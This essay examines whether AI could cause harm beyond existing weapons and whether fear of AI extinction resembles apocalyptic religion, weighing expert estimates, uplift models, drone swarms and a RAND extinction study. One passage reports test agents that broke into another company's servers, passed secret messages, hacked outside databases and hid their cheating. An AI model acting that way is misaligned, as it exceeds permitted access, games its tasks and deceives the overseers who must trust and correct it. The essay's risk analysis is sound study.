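# Whether AI Could Do Harm That Existing Weapons Cannot, and Whether Fear of AI Extinction Is Apocalyptic Belief

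## The two claims and the terms they use

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems could cause human extinction or damage humanity's prospects just as permanently. Some of the people who build the most capable systems take this risk seriously. Others think it fanciful, and two of their objections often come up in public argument. The first, the *weapons claim*, is that AI offers no means of destruction beyond existing weapons and hacking tools, so any danger comes from those and the people who use them. The second, the *religion claim*, is that fear of extinction by AI is a secular form of religious end-times belief in which a machine takes the place of God.

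### The dispute of September 2026

Both claims received wide attention after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. The CBS News article *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quoted his accusation that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...".

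Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, that is, for getting it to do what its builders intend. In a follow-up, which appears in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, he rated the risk from present models as low and said his worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. His figure is therefore mostly about systems that do not exist yet, and tests of present models bear on it only indirectly. The two men were also talking about different periods, since the end of the decade is three or four years off and Hubinger's ten years run to 2036.

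On 9 September the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, about the 10 per cent figure. He called it "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that nobody really knew how to give a sensible one, though NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he called it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1 per cent. According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*, when the presenter asked how AI could cause human extinction, Hinton said it could cause chaos just by talking to people, design biological and computer viruses, and carry out devastating cyberattacks, and that there were "countless other ways". A defender of the weapons claim would point out that viruses and cyberattacks are old kinds of weapon. Much of the disagreement is about whether the "countless other ways" exist.

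The sceptics gave different answers, and some disputed the probabilities. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that month that Hinton's figure of 10 to 20 per cent over the coming decades had no basis in science or research. Hinton answered in October that he was not making a prediction, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese news report. He wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, and said nobody would get into a car that had a 10 per cent chance of overturning. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* objects that AI researchers were putting probabilities on things they had no framework for. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, was milder. He thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon, but found his account of the laboratories plausible and disconcerting.

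Other sceptics disputed how AI would cause extinction. TechCentral.ie's column *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* came closest to the weapons claim. It allowed that today's AI might contribute to humanity's end through autonomous weapons, or by making weapons of mass destruction easier to design, but held that in both cases "the issue is humans". It argued that a language model has no mind and cannot decide to wipe anyone out. The international relations scholar Yossi Mekelberg, who was more worried, also treated technology as neutral, with its users determining whether it does harm.

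Other critics objected to the story itself. Philip Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry had set the terms of the debate by drawing on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines, and that the real counter-argument was about this framing rather than the probabilities. A *New York Times* essay, retold for Romanian readers in Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, placed Coxon last in a line of people proclaiming apocalypse that perhaps began with the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg. It conceded that some of these panics would prove more far-sighted than others.

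### Why either claim could be true without the other

The religion claim comes in several versions, which need different evidence. The first is about structure. Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, compares the Rapture, in which God lifts chosen believers out of the world at its end, with the technological singularity, a supposed point at which self-improving AI makes change too fast for people to foresee. The second is about what people believe in. In *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, Sam Kahn (2026) reads Elon Musk's prediction that money will not matter in 2036 as a religious vision of an ideal future. Kahn is criticizing the hope of salvation through AI, which is different from the fear of it. The third is about motive. In *We Want AI to Kill Us All*, Emmett Rensin (2026) writes that AI probably will not kill us,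 but that we want it to, out of one of our oldest fantasies.

None of these is about what a pathogen or a piece of software can do. Rensin answers the factual question in two words and spends the rest of the essay on desire. The same split appeared in a British debate between Singler and Steven Croft, a former Bishop of Oxford, though they can both be right. According to The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026), Singler said the issue was how people choose to describe the risks of AI, and Croft said the risks were real whatever religious language had got mixed into them.

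Two invented cases show more clearly that the claims are independent. Suppose an engineer with no interest in prophecy comes to fear extinction from AI by extrapolating from test results, but AI in fact adds nothing to the weapons people already have. The weapons claim is then true, and the religion claim is false of her. Now suppose a movement takes its whole picture of the future from the Book of Revelation, and an AI system designs a pathogen that no human scientist could have made. The religion claim is then true of the movement, and the weapons claim is false. Rejecting a belief because of its origin, without examining the evidence, is the genetic fallacy.

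Neither claim alone shows that AI could not end humanity. The weapons claim also needs the premise that existing weapons could not kill everyone, no matter who or what directed them. The religion claim also needs the premise that forecasts resembling religious beliefs, or developed from them, are unreliable enough to reject despite whatever else supports them.

### Weapons and cyber tools

The standard distinction between conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction dates from August 1948, when the UN Commission for Conventional Armaments adopted a definition of the latter. *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 1990) reproduces its wording. The definition covers atomic explosive weapons, "radioactive material weapons" (now called radiological), and lethal chemical and biological weapons. It also covers "any weapons developed in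 the future" whose destructive effect is comparable to that of the atomic bomb or the other weapons listed. Conventional weapons are all the rest, such as guns, bombs, missiles and armed drones.

The commission also had before it a looser proposal from the American adviser Franklin A. Lindsay, who, according to TIME's *ARMAMENTS*, suggested counting any invention that could do as much harm to people and their property as an epidemic or an earthquake. His test was based only on the scale of harm, whereas the adopted text names specific technologies and leaves the list open to others based on their effects. The UN General Assembly still relied on the adopted text in *Prohibition of the development and manufacture of new types of weapons* (2017), which asked the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum for arms negotiations, to keep new types of weapon under review.

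Under this definition, an armed drone steered by AI is still a conventional weapon if it does no more damage than other armed drones. A drone swarm that killed on the scale of an atomic bomb could reasonably be counted among the future weapons the definition covers. The drafters of 1948 had no reason to consider whether a general-purpose AI model is a weapon at all.

The distinction matters because people state the weapons claim loosely. Saying that AI can do no more harm than *conventional* weapons is a much stronger claim than saying that it can do no more harm than *existing* weapons, because existing weapons include nuclear arsenals.

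A cyber tool is software or a technique for breaking into, spying on or damaging computer systems. One example is a botnet, a network of computers that an attacker has infected and controls remotely. *How AI could put humanity at risk*, an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that a swarm of AI agents might within months be able to use a botnet to take over the internet. Cyber tools act on machines, and they kill people only through the systems those machines run, such as electrical grids, water systems or hospitals.

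For both weapons and cyber tools, the quantity to measure is *uplift*, the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the harm done, from using AI rather than what was available without it. A chatbot that recites a procedure the attacker already has in a textbook gives no uplift, even if the transcript looks alarming.

### Catastrophe, extinction and existential risk

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm, such as millions of deaths, from which humanity could recover. The 1918 influenza pandemic, for example, killed tens of millions of people, but humanity survived. Extinction means that nobody is left. The best-known example in the AI literature is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a very capable system given the task of making paper clips ends up turning the whole Earth into paper clip factories. In this story, people die because they are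 in the way, not because the system is malicious.

Existential risk includes both extinction and a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom's 2003 example of such a loss is a "false utopia", a world that looked desirable when people asked for it but in which "things essential to human flourishing have been irreversibly lost". Its inhabitants may be alive and even comfortable. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, was referring to this wider category when he joined the September exchange and wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)".

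Evidence about one level of harm does not apply to the next without further argument. A demonstration that AI helps an attacker shut down a power grid is evidence about serious harm and perhaps catastrophe, whereas Hubinger's estimate was about the death of every human being.

### Superintelligence, agents and control

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. No such system exists. Journalists sometimes call this "artificial general intelligence", but that phrase more often means a system roughly as capable as people. Some critics doubt that the idea of superintelligence is coherent. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals through humans to machines. He says any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can know only what it has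 learned from observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander replies that his argument does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. He argues that newer models are more intelligent than older ones in the ordinary sense of the word, and that if this continues they will at some point surpass humans.

AI may become dangerous before it reaches full superintelligence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that an AI system does not need to exceed all human capabilities to become very useful or very dangerous, and that "it just needs to surpass enough of them".

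An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through software or machines. The OpenAI systems that broke into the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026 were acting as agents, whereas a chatbot that answers one question is not.

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its makers or users did not intend. This definition does not require consciousness, ill will or even a mind, so the TechCentral.ie columnist's point about minds does not settle whether a system can be misaligned. The test is whether its behaviour steers reliably towards a result that nobody asked for. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Misalignment can occur without loss of control, as when operators notice that an agent is misbehaving and shut it down. Hinton worries in particular that humanity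 will get no second attempt if control of AI fails once.

### Apocalypse, eschatology, millenarianism

*How 'apocalypse' became a secular as well as religious idea* (Bleich and Star, 2024) explains that "apocalypse" originally referred to uncovering rather than destruction. Plato used the Greek verb *apokalyptein*, "to uncover", of a patient uncovering his body for a doctor. New Testament writers used the noun for the unveiling of God's plan, and it is the first word of the Book of Revelation, which combines torment for sinners with the return of Christ and eternal salvation for the faithful. Eschatology is a broader term that covers any religion's teaching about the end of the world, judgement and what follows. Millenarianism is the narrower belief in an imminent, total transformation of the world, often through catastrophe, that brings a perfected age. Millenarians therefore look forward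 to what comes after the disaster, and Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) uses this to distinguish Christian millenarian movements from modern fears that technology will simply destroy civilisation.

In its secular sense, an apocalypse is a catastrophe that makes the world irreparably worse, usually with no redemption afterwards. The atomic bomb did much to spread this usage. TIME headlined its short item on the UN's search for a definition of mass destruction "Apocalypse, Up-to-Date". Bleich and Star collected articles from three large American newspapers that used "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic" between 1980 and 2023, and filtered out those centred on religion or entertainment. Of the rest, 9,380 mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI. Nuclear war was mentioned most often until the end of the Cold War. Climate change and disease overtook it in the 1990s, and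 environmental fears dominated the 2010s until Covid-19 made disease prominent again. AI rarely appeared before 2016, but in 2023 it appeared in more of these articles than nuclear war did, for the first time. The count measures what newspapers called apocalyptic, which is a poor guide to how dangerous those things were.

The religious sense has survived. In a Pew survey of December 2022, 39 per cent of American respondents said that they were living in the end times. The idea that the world will end also has sources outside Christianity. Eric Schliesser (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, points to the ancient Stoics, who reached it by reasoning about nature. Their astronomy, as Seneca presented it, implied that the solar system was unstable and that worlds repeatedly end in catastrophe.

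### An order for testing the claims

It makes sense to take the weapons claim first, since experiments, incident reports and physical limits bear on it directly. A reader then has to settle which weapons count as existing, what level of harm is at issue, and whether the claim concerns present systems or a future superintelligence. The next question is whether the known weapons could kill everyone, whoever or whatever directed them. After that comes uplift, the help AI gives attackers, in cyberattacks and then in biology, where researchers can compare attackers who have AI with attackers who do not. The last questions are whether a superhuman agent is a weapon in any useful sense and how much power intelligence gives, and these are the hardest to measure.

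The religion claim can wait until then, because a likeness to religion mainly affects how far to trust the forecasters, and that trust matters most where direct evidence is lacking. The first step in testing the claim is to compare the fear of AI with religious apocalyptic belief feature by feature, including the differences. The second is to ask whether failed prophecies are the right *reference class*, the group of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is.

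## How to test the claim that AI adds nothing to existing weapons

Nobody appears to have published the whole argument for the claim that AI adds nothing to existing weapons. Several sceptics have published parts of it, and the version below combines those parts into the strongest argument they support.

1. Killing people requires physical means, such as an explosive, a poison, a pathogen or the failure of a power grid.
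2. The means of killing people in very large numbers already exist.
3. AI is software, and it can harm people only through those means or through whoever controls them.
4. So AI adds no new danger.
5. So guarding the physical means is enough.

RedState's partisan column *Bill Gates Peddles New Extreme Billion-Death AI Claim* (2026) comes closest to stating the claim in full. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates had told NBC on 27 September that AI was powerful enough to "drive events that cause a billion deaths", though he thought killing everyone would be hard. The columnist answered that an AI might explain how to build an atomic bomb or engineer a virus, but would not supply the enrichment plant or the laboratory, so those were the things to guard.

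TechCentral.ie's columnist allowed two routes to extinction, and both involve kinds of weapon that people already have. Eisikovits (2023) wrote in *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb* that AI had no autonomous access to enough critical infrastructure to do damage on the scale of a nuclear weapon or a pandemic. He was describing the systems of 2023. OpenAI's agents have since broken into another company's servers, though that is far short of running a power station. Gyges (2026) makes the same point about current systems in *AI Isn't That Dangerous*. He writes that most essential equipment is not on the internet, and that an attacker would have to get past a barbed wire fence and an armed guard to touch it.

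None of these writers asserts step 4. The RedState columnist grants that AI poses "certain dangers". Townhall's *Bill Gates Says AI Could Cause Billions of Deaths* (2026) also treats technology as a tool whose danger depends on its users, but it grants that AI could become a weapon of mass destruction in the wrong hands. Step 4 does not follow from the premises, because an existing weapon becomes more dangerous if more people can use it or if the same people use it better. The argument needs a further premise, that AI changes neither who can use existing weapons nor how well they use them, and only evidence can establish that.

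The advice to guard the physical means is better supported. Some of the best support comes from Michael Nielsen, a physicist who thinks superintelligence does pose an existential risk. He recounts how Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. McPhee published the remarks, and at least two people then worked out plausible designs for home-made nuclear weapons. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because the fissile material is still so hard to get. This fits the argument's prediction that knowledge of how to make a weapon can spread without the weapon itself spreading.

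But guards are people and computer systems, and AI may help an attacker get past them. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* lists this among the capabilities to watch for, since an AI "ops coach" might help someone evade the screening of DNA orders or avoid detection by the police. Anyone who relies on guarding the means therefore has to check how well the guards work against an attacker who has AI.

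### Old risks and the demand for a pathway

A November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal draws a similar view from the history of environmental alarms. Its two authors claim no special expertise in AI, but they have spent much of their careers separating the real risks of climate change and nuclear power from apocalyptic claims about them. They conclude that new risks usually look "a lot more like the old risks than is generally acknowledged", and that the remedies are usually more readily available and less sweeping than either the alarmists or their critics suppose.

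The paper applies this to the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, in which agents passed secret messages, hacked outside databases and covered up their cheating. It finds little evidence of volition in their behavior. Training had rewarded undetected cheating, and human hackers had used many of the methods for decades. OpenAI had also set the agents impossible tasks, given them almost unlimited computing budgets and deliberately switched off its standard safeguards. The paper calls misalignment an incoherent concept, since people use the word both for a model that obeys a request to make a bioweapon and for one that hacks a website to find an answer. That is a fair complaint about loose usage, but an agent that hacks a site its operators told it to leave alone is still doing something they did not intend.

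The essay says that AI is "surely" creating new risks and that the question is what sort. It expects catastrophe rather than extinction, brought about mainly by governments, criminals and other groups that use AI as a tool, and it faults a 2025 RAND study for setting nuclear war aside on the grounds that it would leave survivors. Because the essay describes AI as working through familiar means, it is easy to mistake for a defence of the claim that AI adds nothing to existing weapons, but it argues that AI still makes the world more dangerous.

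Skeptics want people who warn about AI to explain how the harm would come about. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, said he did not see how superintelligence could lead to extinction. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* cites a precedent from 1942, when scientists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reactions could release energy faster than the air would dissipate it, and found that they could not. The article argues that people who warn about AI should be as rigorous, and should examine demonstrated capability, likelihood and consequence separately. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay reposted in 2026, adds that published probabilities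 of extinction do not come from any validated model, so they have no authority of their own.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the steps from hazard to harm for six risks, including cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, and sudden and gradual loss of control. This lets readers examine which steps AI changes, which is more than most of the public argument offers. It does not show that any step is likely. Bethe and Konopinski could work from known physics, but nobody has an equation for what attackers will do with a better AI model. The evidence on AI has to come mostly from comparisons, so the choice of baseline matters a great deal.

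### Choosing the baseline

The claim that nothing could do more harm than conventional weapons has been false since 1945. The atomic bombs probably killed more than 200,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, according to Eisikovits, and a biological weapon could spread far beyond where it was released. The serious version of the claim therefore has to compare AI with all existing weapons.

Including nuclear arsenals in the baseline makes the claim much harder to refute. An AI-assisted attack that killed 50,000 people, for example, would not show that AI can do anything worse than existing weapons can. *AI and Cheap Weapons* lends the sceptic some support by naming nuclear and biological weapons as the only world-ending technologies of the past century. But it weakens that support by attributing the short list more to what people have not yet discovered than to restraint in building. The relevant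 measure is how much AI adds to what a particular actor can do, because a weapon can exist without that actor having it. Nine governments hold nuclear weapons, but their arsenals are little guide to what a small group could do.

The test also needs a clear definition of "without AI". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that it is often unclear whether the baseline should include AI systems already in use, and if so, whether to count a company's own systems or only its competitors'. A company deciding whether to release a model may prefer to compare it with models already available. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a slippery slope, above all for models with downloadable weights, because nobody can recall them after release. If each of five successive models raises expected harm by 10 per cent over the one before, every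 release looks like a small step, but after the fifth the harm is 61 per cent above where it started. The weapons claim is about AI as a whole, so its baseline has to be a world without AI.

The test should measure the increase in absolute terms, not as a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives the example that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a large percentage rise in a very rare kind of attack may matter less than a small percentage rise in a common kind.

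Researchers have begun to make such comparisons systematically. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, from historical rates, past cases and expert judgement, and then estimates what the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for a set of cyberattacks, each defined by its attacker, target and method. Its second estimate assumes that every attacker makes full use of AI, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The comparison also has to include defence, because otherwise it measures what attackers gain if defences stay the same. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) summarises a six-step test that Kapoor and colleagues devised for openly released models. An assessor identifies the threat, then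 looks at the existing risk, the existing defences, the evidence of added risk, the ease of defending against it, and the uncertainties and assumptions.

### Four meanings of "adds"

People who agree on the baseline can still talk past each other, because "adds" has at least four meanings and each needs different evidence.

AI might add *a new kind of effect*. Showing this would require describing a way of causing mass death that no existing weapon uses, in enough detail for experts to check it as Bethe's group checked theirs. *Today's AI Threat*, from the Stanford security research centre CISAC, compares AI to nuclear winter rather than to a nuclear strike, meaning an uncertain cascade of disruption through global systems. Its examples are disinformation, polarisation and synthetic media, which do harm without any weapon but are very far from evidence of mass death. Nielsen offers a more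 lethal candidate, mirror bacteria. These are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, and some scientists believe immune systems would fail to recognise them. Scientists thought of them without AI, and many of those scientists have publicly abandoned the work. The example suggests that the list of possible weapons is incomplete, but it is weak evidence that AI will extend it.

*A larger effect* would mean more deaths per attack than existing weapons could cause. Only a catastrophe could prove this directly, so the test has to rely on forecasts. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses of various sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. People can observe the smaller losses, which may help them estimate the larger ones. The forecasters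 put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at under 0.5 per cent by 2030 and under 5 per cent by 2050. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports a study in which 272 human experts put the chance of AI-enabled weapons and mass harm by 2030 higher, at 12 per cent. The two groups answered different questions, and neither figure measures how much harm AI would add, since some of the deaths in these forecasts might have happened without it.

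The third possibility is *cheaper or wider access* to existing weapons. This is the easiest to test, because researchers can give the same task to people with and without AI. GovAI identifies three barriers that now make biological attacks by lone individuals very unlikely: finding a suitable virus, learning the laboratory skills, and planning the operation. It proposes thresholds that would show AI had weakened each barrier. Whether a positive result counts against the weapons claim depends on what counts as adding something. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) counts threats that AI amplifies as well as those it introduces, so by its definition wider access is an addition. A sceptic who counts only new weapons could conclude from the same result that AI has added nothing.

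Finally, AI might add *an agent that chooses its own targets*. Evidence for this would be a system that, in tests or real incidents, keeps pursuing an unintended aim while its operators try to stop it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that this year's International AI Safety Report concluded that present systems cannot cause a loss of control. They would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. One reader of Nielsen's essay remarked that a rogue AI would need no special technology, since it could act through ordinary robots and infrastructure. In that case, AI would add an attacker even if all three premises about physical means were true.

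### An example with numbers

A simple formula shows how danger can grow when the weapons stay the same:

expected yearly deaths = actors × chance of attempt × chance of success × deaths per success

In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people or groups could try a certain kind of attack, and each has a 1 per cent chance of trying in a given year. That makes ten attempts a year on average. One attempt in a hundred succeeds and kills 10,000 people, so there is one success every ten years on average and the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. Suppose AI then makes the attack easy enough for 10,000 actors to try, each still with a 1 per cent chance of trying, and doubles their chance of success. There would be 100 attempts and two successes a year on average, and the expected toll would rise to 20,000 deaths a year without any new weapon.

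| Case | Actors | Chance of attempt | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected yearly deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 | 1% | 1% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Attackers have AI | 10,000 | 1% | 2% | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Defenders then halve both success and deaths | 10,000 | 1% | 1% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Or they keep all but 2,000 actors out | 2,000 | 1% | 2% | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Or they stop 95% of successful attacks | 10,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 10,000 | 1,000 |

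AI has multiplied the expected harm by 20, because there are ten times as many actors and they succeed twice as often. Defence cancels this rise only if it cuts the harm to a twentieth, and a larger cut makes the world safer than it was before AI. Guards and licences reduce the number of actors, screening and police work reduce their success rate, and vaccines or shelters reduce the deaths. Halving two of these factors still leaves five times the original toll.

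The case for guarding the means looks strongest when doing so reduces the chance of success to zero. If nobody outside a few governments can get enriched uranium, nobody else can succeed with a uranium bomb, even if a thousand times as many people try. How close to zero the barrier keeps that chance will differ from weapon to weapon.

The formula gives an average, which doesn't distinguish rare, enormous attacks from smaller, more frequent ones. An attack that killed a billion people once in a million years would also average 1,000 deaths a year, but few people would regard it as the same risk as a smaller attack every decade. The formula doesn't suit an AI that acts for itself either. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that loss of control has no baseline, so there is no past rate of attempts to put into the formula.

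The sceptic can also accept the twentyfold rise but argue that it brings extinction no closer, because each successful attack still kills 10,000 people. This is a good reply, and to answer it, someone who fears extinction has to show either that a single attack could eventually kill everyone or that smaller attacks could set off something much larger.

### Lower barriers, and defenders with AI

Nielsen takes up that burden. He assumes superintelligence has arrived, and argues that people worry too much about whether it escapes control. He thinks the main danger is the power it gives to whoever directs it, together with lower barriers to dangerous technology. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could end humanity, or kill more than 90 per cent of it. Bostrom calls the idea that one exists the vulnerable world hypothesis. Nielsen says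 nobody knows of such a recipe yet, but machines that sped up science might find one that people would have taken centuries to find, or never have found. He doubts that anyone could separate the dangerous discoveries from the useful ones, since quantum mechanics helped to produce both modern materials science and nuclear weapons.

Nielsen also answers the objection that nobody wants the world to end. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult founded in 1987, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including some trained scientists. Its leaders first predicted an apocalypse, then tried to start one. According to the historian Charles Townshend, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin in raids to kill over four million people, yet the cult's attacks killed only dozens. In the terms of the formula, Aum had the will and the physical means, but its low success rate limited the deaths. Nielsen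 fears that AI would give such groups the competence they have lacked.

A defender of the weapons claim will say that this is a fear of human ingenuity used for destruction, not of AI. Nielsen raises this objection himself and calls it correct. He replies that superintelligence would greatly increase the supply of ingenuity. He accepts that killing takes physical means, but disputes that the present list of means is complete and that the expertise and resources needed to use them will stay as scarce as they are.

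The sceptical response he rates highest is that humanity would fight back with everything it has. Governments would control synthesis equipment, laboratories would screen viral sequences, police and intelligence agencies would do their work, and the defenders would have superintelligence too. Townhall makes a political version of this argument, that competing firms would build defensive AI faster than regulators could, and compares it to the good guy with a gun. Gyges argues on technical grounds that an AI able to find a flaw to exploit can also find it to fix, and that more people and money go into fixing flaws than exploiting them. Gyges adds that nothing very bad has happened in the six months or so since AI became an essential security tool.

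Six months is a short time to judge by, because in the invented example, even after the twentyfold rise to two successful attacks a year, more than a third of six-month periods would pass without one. Gyges's argument about fixing flaws is better, but it works best for software, where a single correction can protect every machine that installs it, and human bodies can't be patched that way.

Nielsen answers that fairly simple offensive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, can be very difficult to defend against. He accepts that societies have usually let innovation proceed and dealt with problems as they arose, and that this has worked in thousands of cases. But it works only when institutions can keep up, and sudden change surprises even experts. Admiral William Leahy, for example, had taught physics and chemistry, yet he assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

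The argument is weakest where it depends on two things nobody has observed, a superintelligence and a recipe for ruin. Nielsen admits that the subject is still at the stage of toy models. He also expects people who share his worry to "keep seeming wrong" in the short term, because society will solve the early problems. He may be right, but a sceptic can reasonably complain that several years of successful defence, the evidence we are most likely to see, would hardly count against his forecast. His claim about lower barriers is easier to test, because researchers can already compare attackers who have today's AI with attackers who don't. If those with AI do no better, present systems provide no support for that part of his case.

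## Checking whether known weapons directed by AI could kill everyone

Even if the sceptics are right that AI adds no new means of killing, AI could still end humanity if the known means are enough to kill everyone and an AI, or people using one, used them that way. The main obstacle is that an attacker would have to reach nearly all of the more than eight billion people scattered across the planet.

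Writers mean different things by disaster. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a chapter on military AI for the book *The Era of Global Risk*, count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least a million people across several regions within a few years. Nielsen's recipe for ruin would kill more than 90 per cent of humanity. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research institute RAND, considers a disease that kills 99.99 per cent of people. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a forecasting tournament that defined extinction as a fall to fewer than 5,000 people.

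| Share of 8 billion people killed | Survivors | Who uses the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0125% (1 million deaths) | 7.999 billion | Maas and colleagues, as the least that counts as a global catastrophe |
| 90% | 800 million | Nielsen, as the lower limit for ruin |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Vermeer, as an example of a disease humanity would survive |
| 99.99994% | about 5,000 | The forecasting tournament, as the threshold for extinction |

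Killing gets harder towards the bottom of the table, because the people still alive are those an attack has failed to reach or kill. To get from the second-to-last row to the last, an attacker would have to find about 795,000 survivors of an almost perfectly lethal disease.

### Drone swarms

Conventional weapons kill locally, so they are unlikely to cause extinction, but autonomous drones could remove one limit on their use. An army depends on soldiers, who get tired and can refuse orders. A few people could launch as many autonomous drones as they could buy, and the number of deaths would then depend mainly on their budget. This is why a large swarm is treated as a possible weapon of mass destruction.

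Maas, Matteucci and Cooke conclude that swarms are not yet likely to cause a global catastrophe. Production limits restrict their numbers, and at current and expected costs swarms compare badly with the means of mass killing that states already have. To take invented figures, if a drone costs $1,000 and one in four kills somebody, killing a million people would take 4 million drones and $4 billion. A rich state could afford that, but a nuclear-armed one could kill as many people with a few warheads it already owns. Killing eight billion people would take 32 billion drones and $32 trillion, and the success rate would fall once people went into hiding and began attacking the factories.

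The same chapter describes general barriers to military AI. Early systems tend to be brittle, and a conspicuous failure can discourage commanders from using them, especially when a plan requires many drones to coordinate themselves. The most advanced systems need a lot of computing hardware and scarce expertise. International pressure has also slowed or contained some weapons, including blinding lasers and radiological weapons.

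The chapter predates this year's war between Iran and the United States. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), US forces used AI to help find targets and struck more than 10,000 of them in the first four weeks, while Iran fired thousands of drones and missiles. Armies may be adopting AI faster than the chapter expected, but thousands of drones and missiles are far fewer than 4 million, let alone 32 billion.

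### RAND's attempt to rule out extinction

In May 2025 Vermeer and two RAND colleagues, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They examined whether an AI that tried to kill everyone could succeed, not whether one would try. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate. They did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

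One sound scenario would be enough to refute this hypothesis. Failing to find one supports it only as far as the search was thorough, and this search covered only three scenarios. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a scenario that might cause extinction is not enough. The findings on each scenario are therefore more informative than the overall verdict.

The team supposed that an AI could somehow launch all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads that nine countries hold. Killing eight billion people by blast alone would require each warhead to kill about 670,000. The bombs of 1945 each killed roughly 100,000 people in crowded cities. Many modern warheads are far more powerful, but much of humanity lives in places too small or scattered to target. Vermeer adds that there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland. Soot from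 firestorms would darken the sky, but even if the AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The argument about soot is the least certain part. A report from the US National Academies follows the effects of a nuclear war from detonation through fires, soot and climate to society, and finds a different kind of uncertainty at every step. Scientists remain divided on the outcome, as the title of the Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* suggests. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) still treats famine after a nuclear winter as a possible route to extinction. The comparison with the meteor doesn't set a safe limit either, because nobody knows how much less ash there would have to be for people to survive. Vermeer writes that a nuclear war "would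 probably not kill every human being", which seems about as much as the evidence can support. The RAND report is firmer. In the passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could find "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

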